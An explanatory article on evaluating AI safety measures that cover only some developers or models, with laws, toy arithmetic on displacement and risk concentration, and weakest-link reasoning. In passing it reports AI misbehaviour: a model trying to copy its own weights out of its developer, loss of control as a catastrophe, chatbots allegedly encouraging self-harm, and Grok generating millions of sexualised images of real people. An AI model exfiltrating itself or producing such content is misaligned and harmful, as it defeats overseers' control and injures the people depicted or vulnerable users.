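# Evaluating AI safety measures that cover only some systems or developers

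## What partial safety measures are

A partial AI safety measure applies to only some of the AI systems or developers able to cause a given harm. Most measures now in force are partial. A company's rules for testing its own models don't cover its competitors' models, a state law applies only where there is some connection with the state, and a rule for very large models doesn't cover smaller ones. Systems and developers outside the measure can still cause the harm, so it is not obvious how much good the measure does, or whether a weaker rule for everybody would do more.

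Much of the debate concerns severe harm. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Other measures deal with smaller and more frequent harms, such as chatbots that discuss suicide with teenagers. For both kinds of harm, a *source* is anything the harm can come from: a developer, a model, a deployment of a model in some product, or an agent (a model that acts by using tools such as a web browser).

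A *targeted measure* is a partial measure aimed at the few sources thought to carry most of the risk. A *broad measure* covers all or most sources and usually requires less of each. SB 53 is a targeted measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy institute, says it is designed to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. Many partial measures are not aimed at the riskiest sources. Voluntary policies, for example, cover only the companies cautious enough to write them, and these may already be the safest sources.

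A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Statutes need a criterion that is easier to check, so California's law counts anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training). This is a *compute threshold*, a rule that covers a model once its training has used more than a set number of operations. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

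An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, can be downloaded, so that others can run it and remove its safeguards. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers, usually via a programming interface (API). Most closed models offered this way include some safety mechanisms, such as content filters, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on openness and safety. People who build on open models have to supply their own. A rule that binds the original developer therefore does little to control copies that others run.

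### Five ways of being partial

A safety measure can be partial because it covers only some developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, found twelve companies that had published their own policies for severe risks by December 2025. One of these policies is OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model above a certain level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The undertaking binds no other developer, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that it requires little even of OpenAI. The paper adds that other actors could deploy dangerous capabilities even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems.

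The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", so one company may well have some models that carry these duties and others that don't. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text of that part of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to this class. The European Commission can also decide to add a model because of its capability or impact.

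New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is partial by jurisdiction. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, regardless of where the company is headquartered. It therefore covers a Californian laboratory with New York customers, but not a foreign laboratory whose model has no connection with New York, however capable that model is.

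A safety measure may also cover only part of the supply chain, in which one company trains a model, another builds an application on it, and a third may offer that application to the public. In AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, the duties fall on the "operator", the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. The operator must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. A company that trained the underlying model has these duties only if it also runs a platform. This pattern is common in American state law. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*, state laws have mostly set either safety rules for a small set of frontier developers upstream or rules for particular uses, such as chatbots or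 deepfakes, downstream.

The smallest scale is a single group of agents working on a shared task. *MAS-Guard* (2026) proposes a safeguard for such groups. It distinguishes agents whose inner workings allow a local check from opaque agents, such as one rented from another company, that the operator can reach only through their external interfaces. A safeguard installed inside the first kind is partial because it covers only some of the agents. No single agent has access to the whole exchange, and unsafe behaviour can arise when two agents interact, so *MAS-Guard* adds checks on the traffic between agents, users and tools.

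Real measures combine several kinds of limits on coverage. SB 53, for example, is a state law with a compute threshold, and it reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Measures also overlap. A company that one measure doesn't cover may be covered by several others, so it is risky to assume that the company is unrestrained.

### Why full coverage is rare

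The most obvious reason some safety measures cover only some developers is that no legislature governs them all. In the United States, Congress has so far left the matter to the states. In November 2026, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reported that California's law had been in force since January and that New York's was about to take effect. He also noted that Illinois would require independent audits from 2028, that Connecticut had a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress had not yet become law.

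Another reason to cover only some systems or developers is to limit the burden of safety measures. The California legislature's stated aim was to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Engineers face the same problem inside a group of agents. *MAS-Shield* (2025), another defence for agent groups, notes that heavy scrutiny at every step, such as having several agents debate or vote, often takes more resources than the task itself. Its targeted defence includes a step called Critical Agent Selection and reserves the most resource-intensive review for signals that look suspicious or ambiguous.

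Some developers decline to take part when safety measures are voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and a group of technology executives agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that includes four layers of safety controls but no penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but that neither company signed. Both companies do appear on METR's list of firms with their own safety policies. The original text also had no timeline. The six signatories have since accepted some dates, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Similarly, twenty companies have joined the earlier commitments, made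 at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, to publish a frontier safety policy, but METR counts twelve published policies.

### What happens to the total harm

A hypothetical town has twenty pubs and a hundred assaults a year, sixty of them at three of the pubs. The council orders those three to close at midnight and employ trained door staff.

The three pubs' *risk share*, the fraction of total expected harm that the covered sources would cause without the measure, is 60 per cent. Suppose the order prevents half of their assaults, or 30. Its *efficacy*, the fraction of a covered source's expected harm that the measure removes at that source, is then 50 per cent. Some drinkers go to a pub that stays open, and six assaults happen there instead. *Displacement*, the fraction of the removed harm that reappears at uncovered sources, is therefore a fifth. A few other landlords notice how quiet the three pubs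 have become and hire their own door staff, which prevents four assaults. This is *spillover*, a reduction in harm at uncovered sources that the measure causes. The town ends up with 28 fewer assaults, although a count at the three pubs alone would show 30 fewer.

Nobody has figures this precise for AI. Even efficacy is hard to measure, and signing up is a poor guide to it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments that sixteen companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards into thirty yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have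 good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the sixteen also barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights was a poor fit for them. Still, a count of signatories would have treated all sixteen as equally covered, which they plainly were not.

Evidence on displacement is more indirect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on access to models, on their own, tend to shift demand to less transparent suppliers. It points to the spread of quantized models (compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware) and to users switching to APIs in other countries. These are signs that use moves, but they don't show how much harm moves with it, since most people who switch presumably have no harmful intent.

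*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, says that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have effects across the United States and abroad. That makes spillover plausible, but influence on other governments counts as spillover only once it reduces harm somewhere.

The pub example also assumes that total harm is the sum of the individual assaults. An *aggregation rule* describes how the risks from individual sources combine into total risk, and addition is only one possible rule. If someone can build a weapon with just one unguarded model, the least protected model may determine the total risk, and guarding the other nineteen achieves little.

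### Compared with what?

To judge whether a partial safety measure works, an evaluator has to specify the harm, the period and the alternative. The evaluator can then ask how much lower total expected harm would be over that period with the measure than under the alternative. Common alternatives are no measure at all, a broad but weak measure, and waiting for full coverage. The same measure can look better than one of these and worse than another.

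Compared with no measure, the order prevents 28 assaults a year and is worth having unless it costs too much. But it is hard to know what would have happened without it. If one of the three landlords was about to hire door staff anyway, the council cannot count his staff as an effect of the order. The same problem applies to SB 53. The legislature recorded that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail. The law's effect is only what it adds to that, which is less than the effect of the frameworks. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on their commitments partly to show whether the commitments led them to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

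Baselines also matter for a single model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds over a stated baseline, such as what rivals' models already allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses a different baseline. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot rely on that exception merely because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

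The alternative might instead be a broad, weak measure, such as plastic glasses in all twenty pubs. The order to the three pubs is better if the glasses prevent fewer than 28 assaults in a hundred and worse if they prevent more, even though the order itself is the same in both cases. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions is a real example of a broad measure, at least within one state. It covers both developers and deployers, but mostly requires them to pass on information, keep records, make disclosures and let affected people exercise certain rights. It replaced a more demanding risk-management law before that law took effect.

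Waiting is harder to assess because it depends on politics. Suppose a national licensing law will arrive in two years, replace the council's order and halve assaults in every pub. Acting now prevents 56 assaults in the meantime, but it may also reduce pressure for the national law and delay it. Each year of delay would mean 22 more assaults, because the order prevents 28 a year and the law would prevent 50. Waiting would therefore be better only if the order delayed the law by more than about two and a half years. A much shorter delay would be enough if the order were weaker, or if the law were stronger and close to passing.

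Waiting for a national law may still lead to only partial coverage. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers only makers of very large models that have AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft borrows language from California's laws, which suggests that an early state measure can make a later federal one easier to write. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

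On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation meant to close a "gap" in federal oversight (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). SB 53 also leaves room to widen coverage later. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. Whether starting with partial coverage is better than waiting depends on whether coverage is later widened, and on how much harm uncovered developers can do before then.

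## The arithmetic of covering a few sources or many

The town's 28 fewer assaults follow from a formula that fits any partial measure. Take the total expected harm without the measure as 1, and write s for the risk share, e for efficacy and d for displacement. The measure removes s·e at the covered sources, and displacement cuts this reduction to s·e·(1−d). The uncovered sources would have caused 1−s, and spillover lowers this by a fraction g. So

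net reduction = s·e·(1−d) + (1−s)·g

For the pubs, s is 0.6, e is 0.5, d is 0.2 and g is 0.1 (four of the forty assaults expected at the other pubs). The formula gives 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28.

Displacement can exceed 1, meaning that more harm comes back than the measure removed. This happens if people who leave a guarded model do more harm with an unguarded one than they would have done without the measure. The measure then increases total harm unless spillover makes up the difference.

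### Three developers out of ten

Take a hypothetical case in which ten developers could cause some harm and three of them account for 80 per cent of it. A targeted measure that is 60 per cent effective on those three removes 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the total harm. A broad measure that is 30 per cent effective on all ten removes 30 per cent. If there is no displacement or spillover, the targeted measure removes much more harm and burdens only three companies.

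The two measures draw level when 0.48 × (1−d) = 0.30, which gives d = 0.375. If more than 37.5 per cent of the removed harm reappears at the other seven developers, the broad measure is better. Writing b for the efficacy of a broad measure that covers everyone, and leaving spillover aside, the *break-even displacement* is

d* = 1 − b/(s·e)

Spillover raises this figure a little. If the seven uncovered developers copy enough of the new practices to cut their own harm by a tenth, the reduction grows by two percentage points and the break-even displacement rises to about 42 per cent.

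Modest errors in both s and e can remove most of the 18-point lead, because the two are multiplied. If the three developers account for 65 per cent of the harm and the measure's efficacy is 50 per cent, it removes 32.5 per cent of the harm. Displacement of only 8 per cent would then eliminate what remains of the lead.

Efficacy is also easy to overstate, because a developer may respond to better safety by taking more risk elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI labs that divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers. When safety work in the model becomes more productive, the labs race faster and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. If the three covered developers lost 30 per cent of their gain this way, a nominal efficacy of 60 per cent would be 42 per cent in practice, and the break-even displacement would fall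 to 11 per cent.

The two measures can also be combined, with the strict rule for the three developers and the mild one for the other seven. Without displacement, the combination removes 54 per cent of the harm, only six points more than the strict rule alone, which seems a small gain for covering seven more companies. At 37.5 per cent displacement, the strict rule alone removes 30 per cent and the combination about 41 per cent, because the displaced harm moves to developers that now have some protection. The mild rule therefore adds nearly twice as much when displacement is high.

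### How the result depends on concentration

The calculations so far assume that three developers account for 80 per cent of the harm. Whether real AI risk is that concentrated is an empirical question, but a standard curve, the *Pareto distribution*, shows how much the answer matters. In this distribution, the fraction of sources with a risk above x is proportional to x^(−α). A low α means a heavy tail, in which a few sources are far riskier than the rest. As α rises, the tail thins and the sources become more alike.

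The share of total risk that the riskiest fraction p carries has a simple form. Call the smallest risk m. The riskiest fraction p then begins at m·p^(−1/α). Averaged over all sources, the risk is α·m/(α−1), and the part of this average that comes from sources above the cut-off is α·m·p^(1−1/α)/(α−1). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

share of the top fraction p = p^(1−1/α)

This works only for α above 1, because the average is infinite otherwise. The table applies it to the riskiest 30 per cent of sources, with the same efficacies of 60 and 30 per cent.

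| α | Share of the riskiest 30% | Targeted measure removes | Break-even displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 80% | 48% | 37.5% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 27% | already behind |
| all sources equal | 30% | 18% | already behind |

The targeted measure is twice as effective as the broad one, so it prevents at least as much harm only if the sources it covers cause at least half of the total. They do when α is below about 2.4. At an α of 2, harm is still distributed very unequally, but even a little displacement would erase the targeted measure's advantage.

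The Pareto formula describes large populations, so it is a better guide to thousands of deployments or agents than to a handful of frontier developers. If ten developers were drawn from a distribution with an α of 1.23, the top three would typically hold closer to 60 per cent of the risk than to the 80 per cent the formula gives, because much of the theoretical share comes from rare, very large risks that a group of ten usually doesn't include.

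### When harms add up

The calculation so far adds up the harm from each source, which is about right for many everyday harms. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself does that damage regardless of what other companies' chatbots do, and the same is true for most fraud and for biased hiring decisions. Even when sources tend to fail together, the expected total harm is still the sum of the expected harms from each source.

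When a harm is the sum of contributions from many sources, a measure can leave out the small ones and still work. For example, a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* notes that countries can mitigate climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little greenhouse gas to matter.

### When any one source is enough

Some catastrophes can happen only once, and any of several developers could set them off. Loss of control is the clearest candidate, since a model that escapes from one company needs no help from another company's model. If the sources are independent and source i has a probability p_i of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

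1 − ∏(1−p_i)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together each source's chance of *not* causing it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses this rule as the base case in its model of competing developers.

When the individual probabilities are small, the combined probability is close to their sum. Ten developers at 1 per cent each give a combined probability of 9.6 per cent, and making three of them perfectly safe lowers it to 6.8 per cent, a cut of 29 per cent. When the individual probabilities are large, covering only a few developers helps much less. Ten developers at 30 per cent each give 97.2 per cent, and making three of them perfectly safe still leaves 91.8 per cent. In this case, each additional developer made safe lowers the combined probability by more than the one before, from 1.2 percentage points for the first to 30 for the last.

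Even so, the targeted measure can still reduce risk more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI development, measures danger as *hazard*, which adds up over time. A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Hazards from independent sources also add up, so whichever measure removes more hazard leaves the lower probability. The paper cites an example in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75 per cent, or a hazard of about 1.39. Suppose three developers carry 80 per cent of that hazard. If the targeted measure cuts their hazard by 60 per cent, the probability falls to 51 per cent. If the broad measure cuts all hazard by 30 per cent, it falls to 62 per cent. The targeted measure still does better, but it removes less than a third of the probability, compared with nearly half of the harm when harms were simply added.

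The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how a developer could argue that its AI is safe, considers a version of the formula for the many subsystems in one deployment and rejects it. One reason is that developers may see a failed attempt, such as a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company, and tighten controls on all similar systems before the next attempt. The same could happen between companies if they hear of each other's near misses in time, and the formula would then overstate the risk.

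AI agents built partly from the same components may fail in the same ways, according to warnings collected in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics. In the extreme case, ten developers share one flaw that has a 30 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is then 30 per cent, much lower than if the developers' risks were independent. But fixing the flaw at nine of them would leave the risk at 30 per cent, so the useful target is the shared component.

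### When attackers choose the model

People who want to misuse a model can switch to another if the first is protected. Suppose ten models are equally good at helping with a cyberattack, attackers use them equally, and a measure makes nine of them impossible to misuse. If every attacker moves to the tenth, the measure prevents no harm. In the formula, s is 0.9, e is 1 and d is 1, so the product is zero. A broad measure that stopped 30 per cent of attempts on every model would remove 30 per cent of the harm, because attackers would gain nothing by switching. This reverses the ranking from the three-developer example, even though the targeted measure covers nine of the ten models and works perfectly on those nine.

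This rule plausibly applies to deliberate misuse by people with time and some skill, such as help with weapons or serious hacking. It fits impulsive misuse less well. If 40 per cent of the attackers give up when their usual model refuses, displacement is 60 per cent, and covering nine of the ten removes 36 per cent of the harm, slightly more than the broad measure does.

Uncovered models also have to be capable enough to help cause the harm. If only three of ten models can give real help with a biological weapon, covering those three is full coverage for that harm until another model catches up. Much of the case for targeting frontier models depends on this capability gap and how long it lasts.

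The broad measure can also fail. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* includes a short model of a defender and an attacker, in which the attacker gives up once an attack would take more effort than it is worth to him. A broad measure that makes every model slightly harder to misuse may leave all of them well below that point and so deter nobody.

When the outcome depends on the least protected capable model, it matters who makes that model and where. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. This suggests that a rule in only one of the three places would leave poorly graded developers uncovered in the other two. The grades assess companies' safety in general, though, so they don't prove that these companies' models are the easiest to misuse.

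### When the first developer decides the outcome

Alternatively, only the winner of the race may matter. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, described a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and the first system far beyond human ability, or whoever controls it, might be able to shape the world at will. The other developers' safety measures would then make little difference.

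Jensen and colleagues model this as an alternative to their base case. The chance of a safe outcome becomes the average of the developers' safety levels, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Under this rule, a developer's *risk share* therefore depends on both how likely it is to win and how careless it is.

Suppose three developers have a combined 80 per cent chance of winning the race, and whoever wins has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The targeted measure cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent if one of these three wins. If it doesn't affect the race, total risk falls from 50 to 26 per cent, compared with 35 per cent under the broad measure. But safety work may slow the three down. If their combined chance of winning drops from 80 to 50 per cent, total risk under the targeted measure is also 35 per cent. The slowdown is a form of displacement because it makes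 a less careful developer more likely to win, even though no user has switched models. The three lose 37.5 per cent of their original chance of winning, exactly the displacement figure found earlier.

Such a slowdown follows from how Jensen and colleagues set up the contest. Each developer splits its computing power between safety and performance, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. A rule that makes some developers shift computing power to safety therefore lowers their chance of winning and raises the others'. The model also suggests a quite different targeted measure, subsidising one developer's computing power. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. But a small subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. These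 results come from numerical solutions with two developers who cannot enter or leave the race, so they give little indication of how large a real subsidy would have to be.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related model with two firms and a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is beyond the threshold. Suppose the leader is twelve steps beyond it and its rival nine. A measure that slows only the leader can't reduce the leading distance below nine, because the rival would then be in front. The paper also assumes that each extra step adds no more hazard than the step before, so going from twelve to nine removes at most a quarter of the hazard. To reduce it further, the measure would have to cover the rival too.

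The claim that AI risk depends only on the first developer is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and that some could arise long after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. It says that solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and applying the solution to every frontier system would remove only one of these risks. If that is right, a careful first developer reduces the risk when AGI first arrives, but later risks must be estimated separately.

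### Harms that no single source causes

The formulas all assign harm to particular sources, but some harms are hard to assign this way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts the ways humanity might deploy AI that it could not survive, first by whether one development team was mainly responsible, and includes a category for cases where none was. The unsafe exchanges between agents that *MAS-Guard* is meant to catch are a small-scale example. If two agents are harmless on their own and cause damage only when they interact, there is no good way to divide the risk between them. It is better to estimate how much harm a measure prevents by changing one agent, given what the other does.

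A single measure will also apply to several kinds of harm, and the effect of partial coverage is calculated differently for each. A strict safety law for three developers might remove 48 per cent of the harm that adds up across sources and almost none of the harm from determined attackers. An evaluator has to estimate the reduction for each kind of harm separately and then weight the results by how much harm each kind causes, because a single efficacy figure for the whole law would not show this difference.

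### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out much of this reasoning in 1983 for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea breaches the lowest stretch, so everyone gets the protection of the lowest dyke. This is a *weakest-link* good. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. Asteroid defence is an example, because one successful deflection protects everyone.

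In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply these categories to AI. They connect weakest-link goods with basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. Their examples of best-shot goods are technical breakthroughs, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

The lowest dyke is a good picture of misuse by determined attackers, but a much less reliable account of what developers will do. The islanders all want to stay dry, and nobody can benefit from slacking, because a lower dyke floods its builder too. Theory therefore predicts little free riding with weakest-link goods and a lot with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments.

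*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that the cost of getting past the safeguards of four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. If AI safeguards worked like the dykes, they would all be about equally strong, because no developer would have a reason to make its safeguards stronger than the weakest developer's. But developers presumably benefit from their own strong safeguards, perhaps through a better reputation or less trouble with regulators. And a developer with weak safeguards may suffer very little of the harm they let through.

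Varian's version, written with the reliability of computer systems in mind, allows for such differences. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Adding participants makes the system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio. This is discouraging for AI, because the number of developers able to build a given capability tends to grow. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* adds that groups cooperate more easily when private and collective interests converge, as they do on the island but may not in a race between AI companies.

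Brooks has a more basic objection to the island example, which is that a nervous resident can build a dyke around his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. With two residents on a square island, this takes five lengths of dyke in total, against four if they cooperate. The extra length means that one careless neighbour need not drown everyone. Those exposed to AI risks can protect themselves in a similar way. A hospital can patch its software, and a company that makes DNA to order can check what its customers are asking for. Where such defences are good, the least protected model matters less, and a partial measure keeps more of its value.

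Most real cases probably lie between the sum and the minimum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, describes rules that rank contributions from smallest to largest and give the smallest the most weight. If nine models score 90 out of 100 for protection and one scores zero, a plain average gives 81 and the weakest-link rule gives zero. If half of attackers find the weakest model, 30 per cent get only as far as the next weakest and 20 per cent stop at the one after that, the weighted average is 45. Estimating those weights requires finding out how attackers search, which is more useful than arguing over whether AI safety is a weakest-link problem.

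The best-shot category fits AI research better than AI deployment. AI Impacts grouped the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe with asteroid defence, as a problem that a single best effort could solve. If so, it might make sense to fund only the one or two most promising research groups. But publishing a safety method, unlike deflecting an asteroid, does not remove the danger. The method protects people only where developers use it, and its adoption may well follow the weakest-link rule.

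Best-shot goods are also easy to confuse with the rule that the first developer decides the outcome, since only one developer counts in both cases. The outcome depends on the developer that has done the most for safety if the good is best-shot, but on the fastest developer in a race, which may have done the least. AI Impacts therefore put the problem of rival governments seizing the benefits of superintelligence in another of Barrett's categories, *mutual restraint*, where the good is everybody refraining from something. Hirshleifer's two categories don't cover this because they deal with people who contribute too little, while the problem in a race is partly that developers do too much.

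Varian's analysis of liability comes closest to addressing the choice between targeted and broad measures. He finds that when efforts add up, the law should make whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for it, and need not hold the others liable. This rule does not generally work in the weakest-link case. There, the court has to set a standard of care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the damage.

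## How unevenly AI risk is spread across developers

In the earlier example, three of the ten developers caused 80 per cent of the harm. Nobody has measured such shares for AI, so there are only proxies, such as how many people use each product, which models are capable enough to cause a particular harm, and how many harmful outputs each tool has produced. Estimates based on these proxies differ from one harm to another, and they also depend on whether the source of risk is defined as a company, a website or the underlying model.

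### Harms that grow with use

If every conversation with a chatbot carries the same small chance of dangerous medical advice, a developer's share of the harm equals its share of conversations. According to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's digest of traffic estimates, ChatGPT had 56.6 per cent of web visits to the seven largest general assistants in October 2026, Google's Gemini had 24.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude had 11.7 per cent. A rule for the developers of these three assistants would cover 93 per cent of the visits.

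The true figure for all chatbot use is lower because the seven assistants don't include Meta AI (which runs inside Meta's own apps), big Chinese assistants such as Doubao, or companion apps such as Character.AI. Companion apps could matter a great deal for harms like encouraging self-harm.

The shares also depend on what is counted. In January 2026 ChatGPT had 64.5 per cent of web visits, but Fortune (2026) reported that its share among mobile apps early that year was only 45.3 per cent, with Gemini at 25.2. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts ChatGPT's share of users in May at 46.4 per cent, Gemini's at 27.7 and Claude's at 10.3. Two or three companies have most of the use on every measure.

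The leading companies can change quickly. Claude had 2.3 per cent of web visits in January, so a rule written then to name the leading companies might well have left Anthropic out. Shares also vary by country. DeepSeek has 3.5 per cent of visits worldwide but 32 per cent in Russia.

This estimate's weakest assumption is that every conversation is equally risky. If a developer with 2 per cent of the use does ten times as much harm per conversation as the others, it causes 17 per cent of the harm, and traffic figures would not show this. Lawsuits don't establish whether harm is proportional to use either. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. These two companies have the most users, so the claims are consistent with harm being proportional to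 use, but the companies are also attractive to sue because they can pay large damages.

### Harms that need the highest capability

Some harms are possible only with the most capable models, so most developers can't be a source of them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September, and Momentic reports that Google at first gave access only to cybersecurity defenders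 and partners.

By this sign, the number of developers with such a model went from one to three in about six months. The sign is rough because restrictions reflect caution as well as capability. A careless developer might release an equally capable model to everybody, and a secretive one might keep its model for internal use. Still, for a harm that requires this level of capability, covering the right three developers would for now be close to full coverage.

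The same three companies have the best overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, although the highest grade is only a C+. A measure aimed at developers with poor safety practices would therefore miss the ones that matter most for this kind of harm. But a measure aimed at these three companies would achieve less if they already do some of what it requires.

### Counting sexualised images

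Sexual images made from photographs of real people without their consent are one of the few AI harms that outsiders have counted. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Over the next nine days, Grok's account on the social network X posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

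The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a separate estimate that included men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images, from a slightly longer period, as sexualised. That scales up to about three million images. Sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the definition of "sexualised" matters much more, and the group's definition included people in swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

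Other public counts are far smaller. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 items over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask each other for such material. Much of this material is more explicit than a picture of somebody in a bikini, so the counts don't measure quite the same thing.

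Grok may not have carried most of the risk. People could count its images because Grok posted them in public, whereas a "nudify" service, which undresses the person in an uploaded photograph, normally gives the result only to the customer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites with such tools, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. If one visitor in ten made a single image, that would be about four million images a month, more than either estimate for Grok's burst. The real rate could be much higher or lower.

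Grok's lead was also brief. X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again the following week. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found more than 33,000 requests to Grok to alter women's appearance in February and 15,000 in March, though Grok seems to have mostly stopped complying. Conger and colleagues point out that the new restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users make images in private. Public images became rarer, but the total, including private images, may have fallen by less.

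Traffic to the nudify websites is uneven, though less so than traffic to chatbots. The largest site had just over 9 million monthly visitors, about 22 per cent of the combined total, which counts people once for each site they visit. The ten largest received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator, a news site that tracks nudify services, found a little over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top sites on its list. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's higher figure includes face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lack safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference. Many visitors to those tools presumably use them for harmless purposes.

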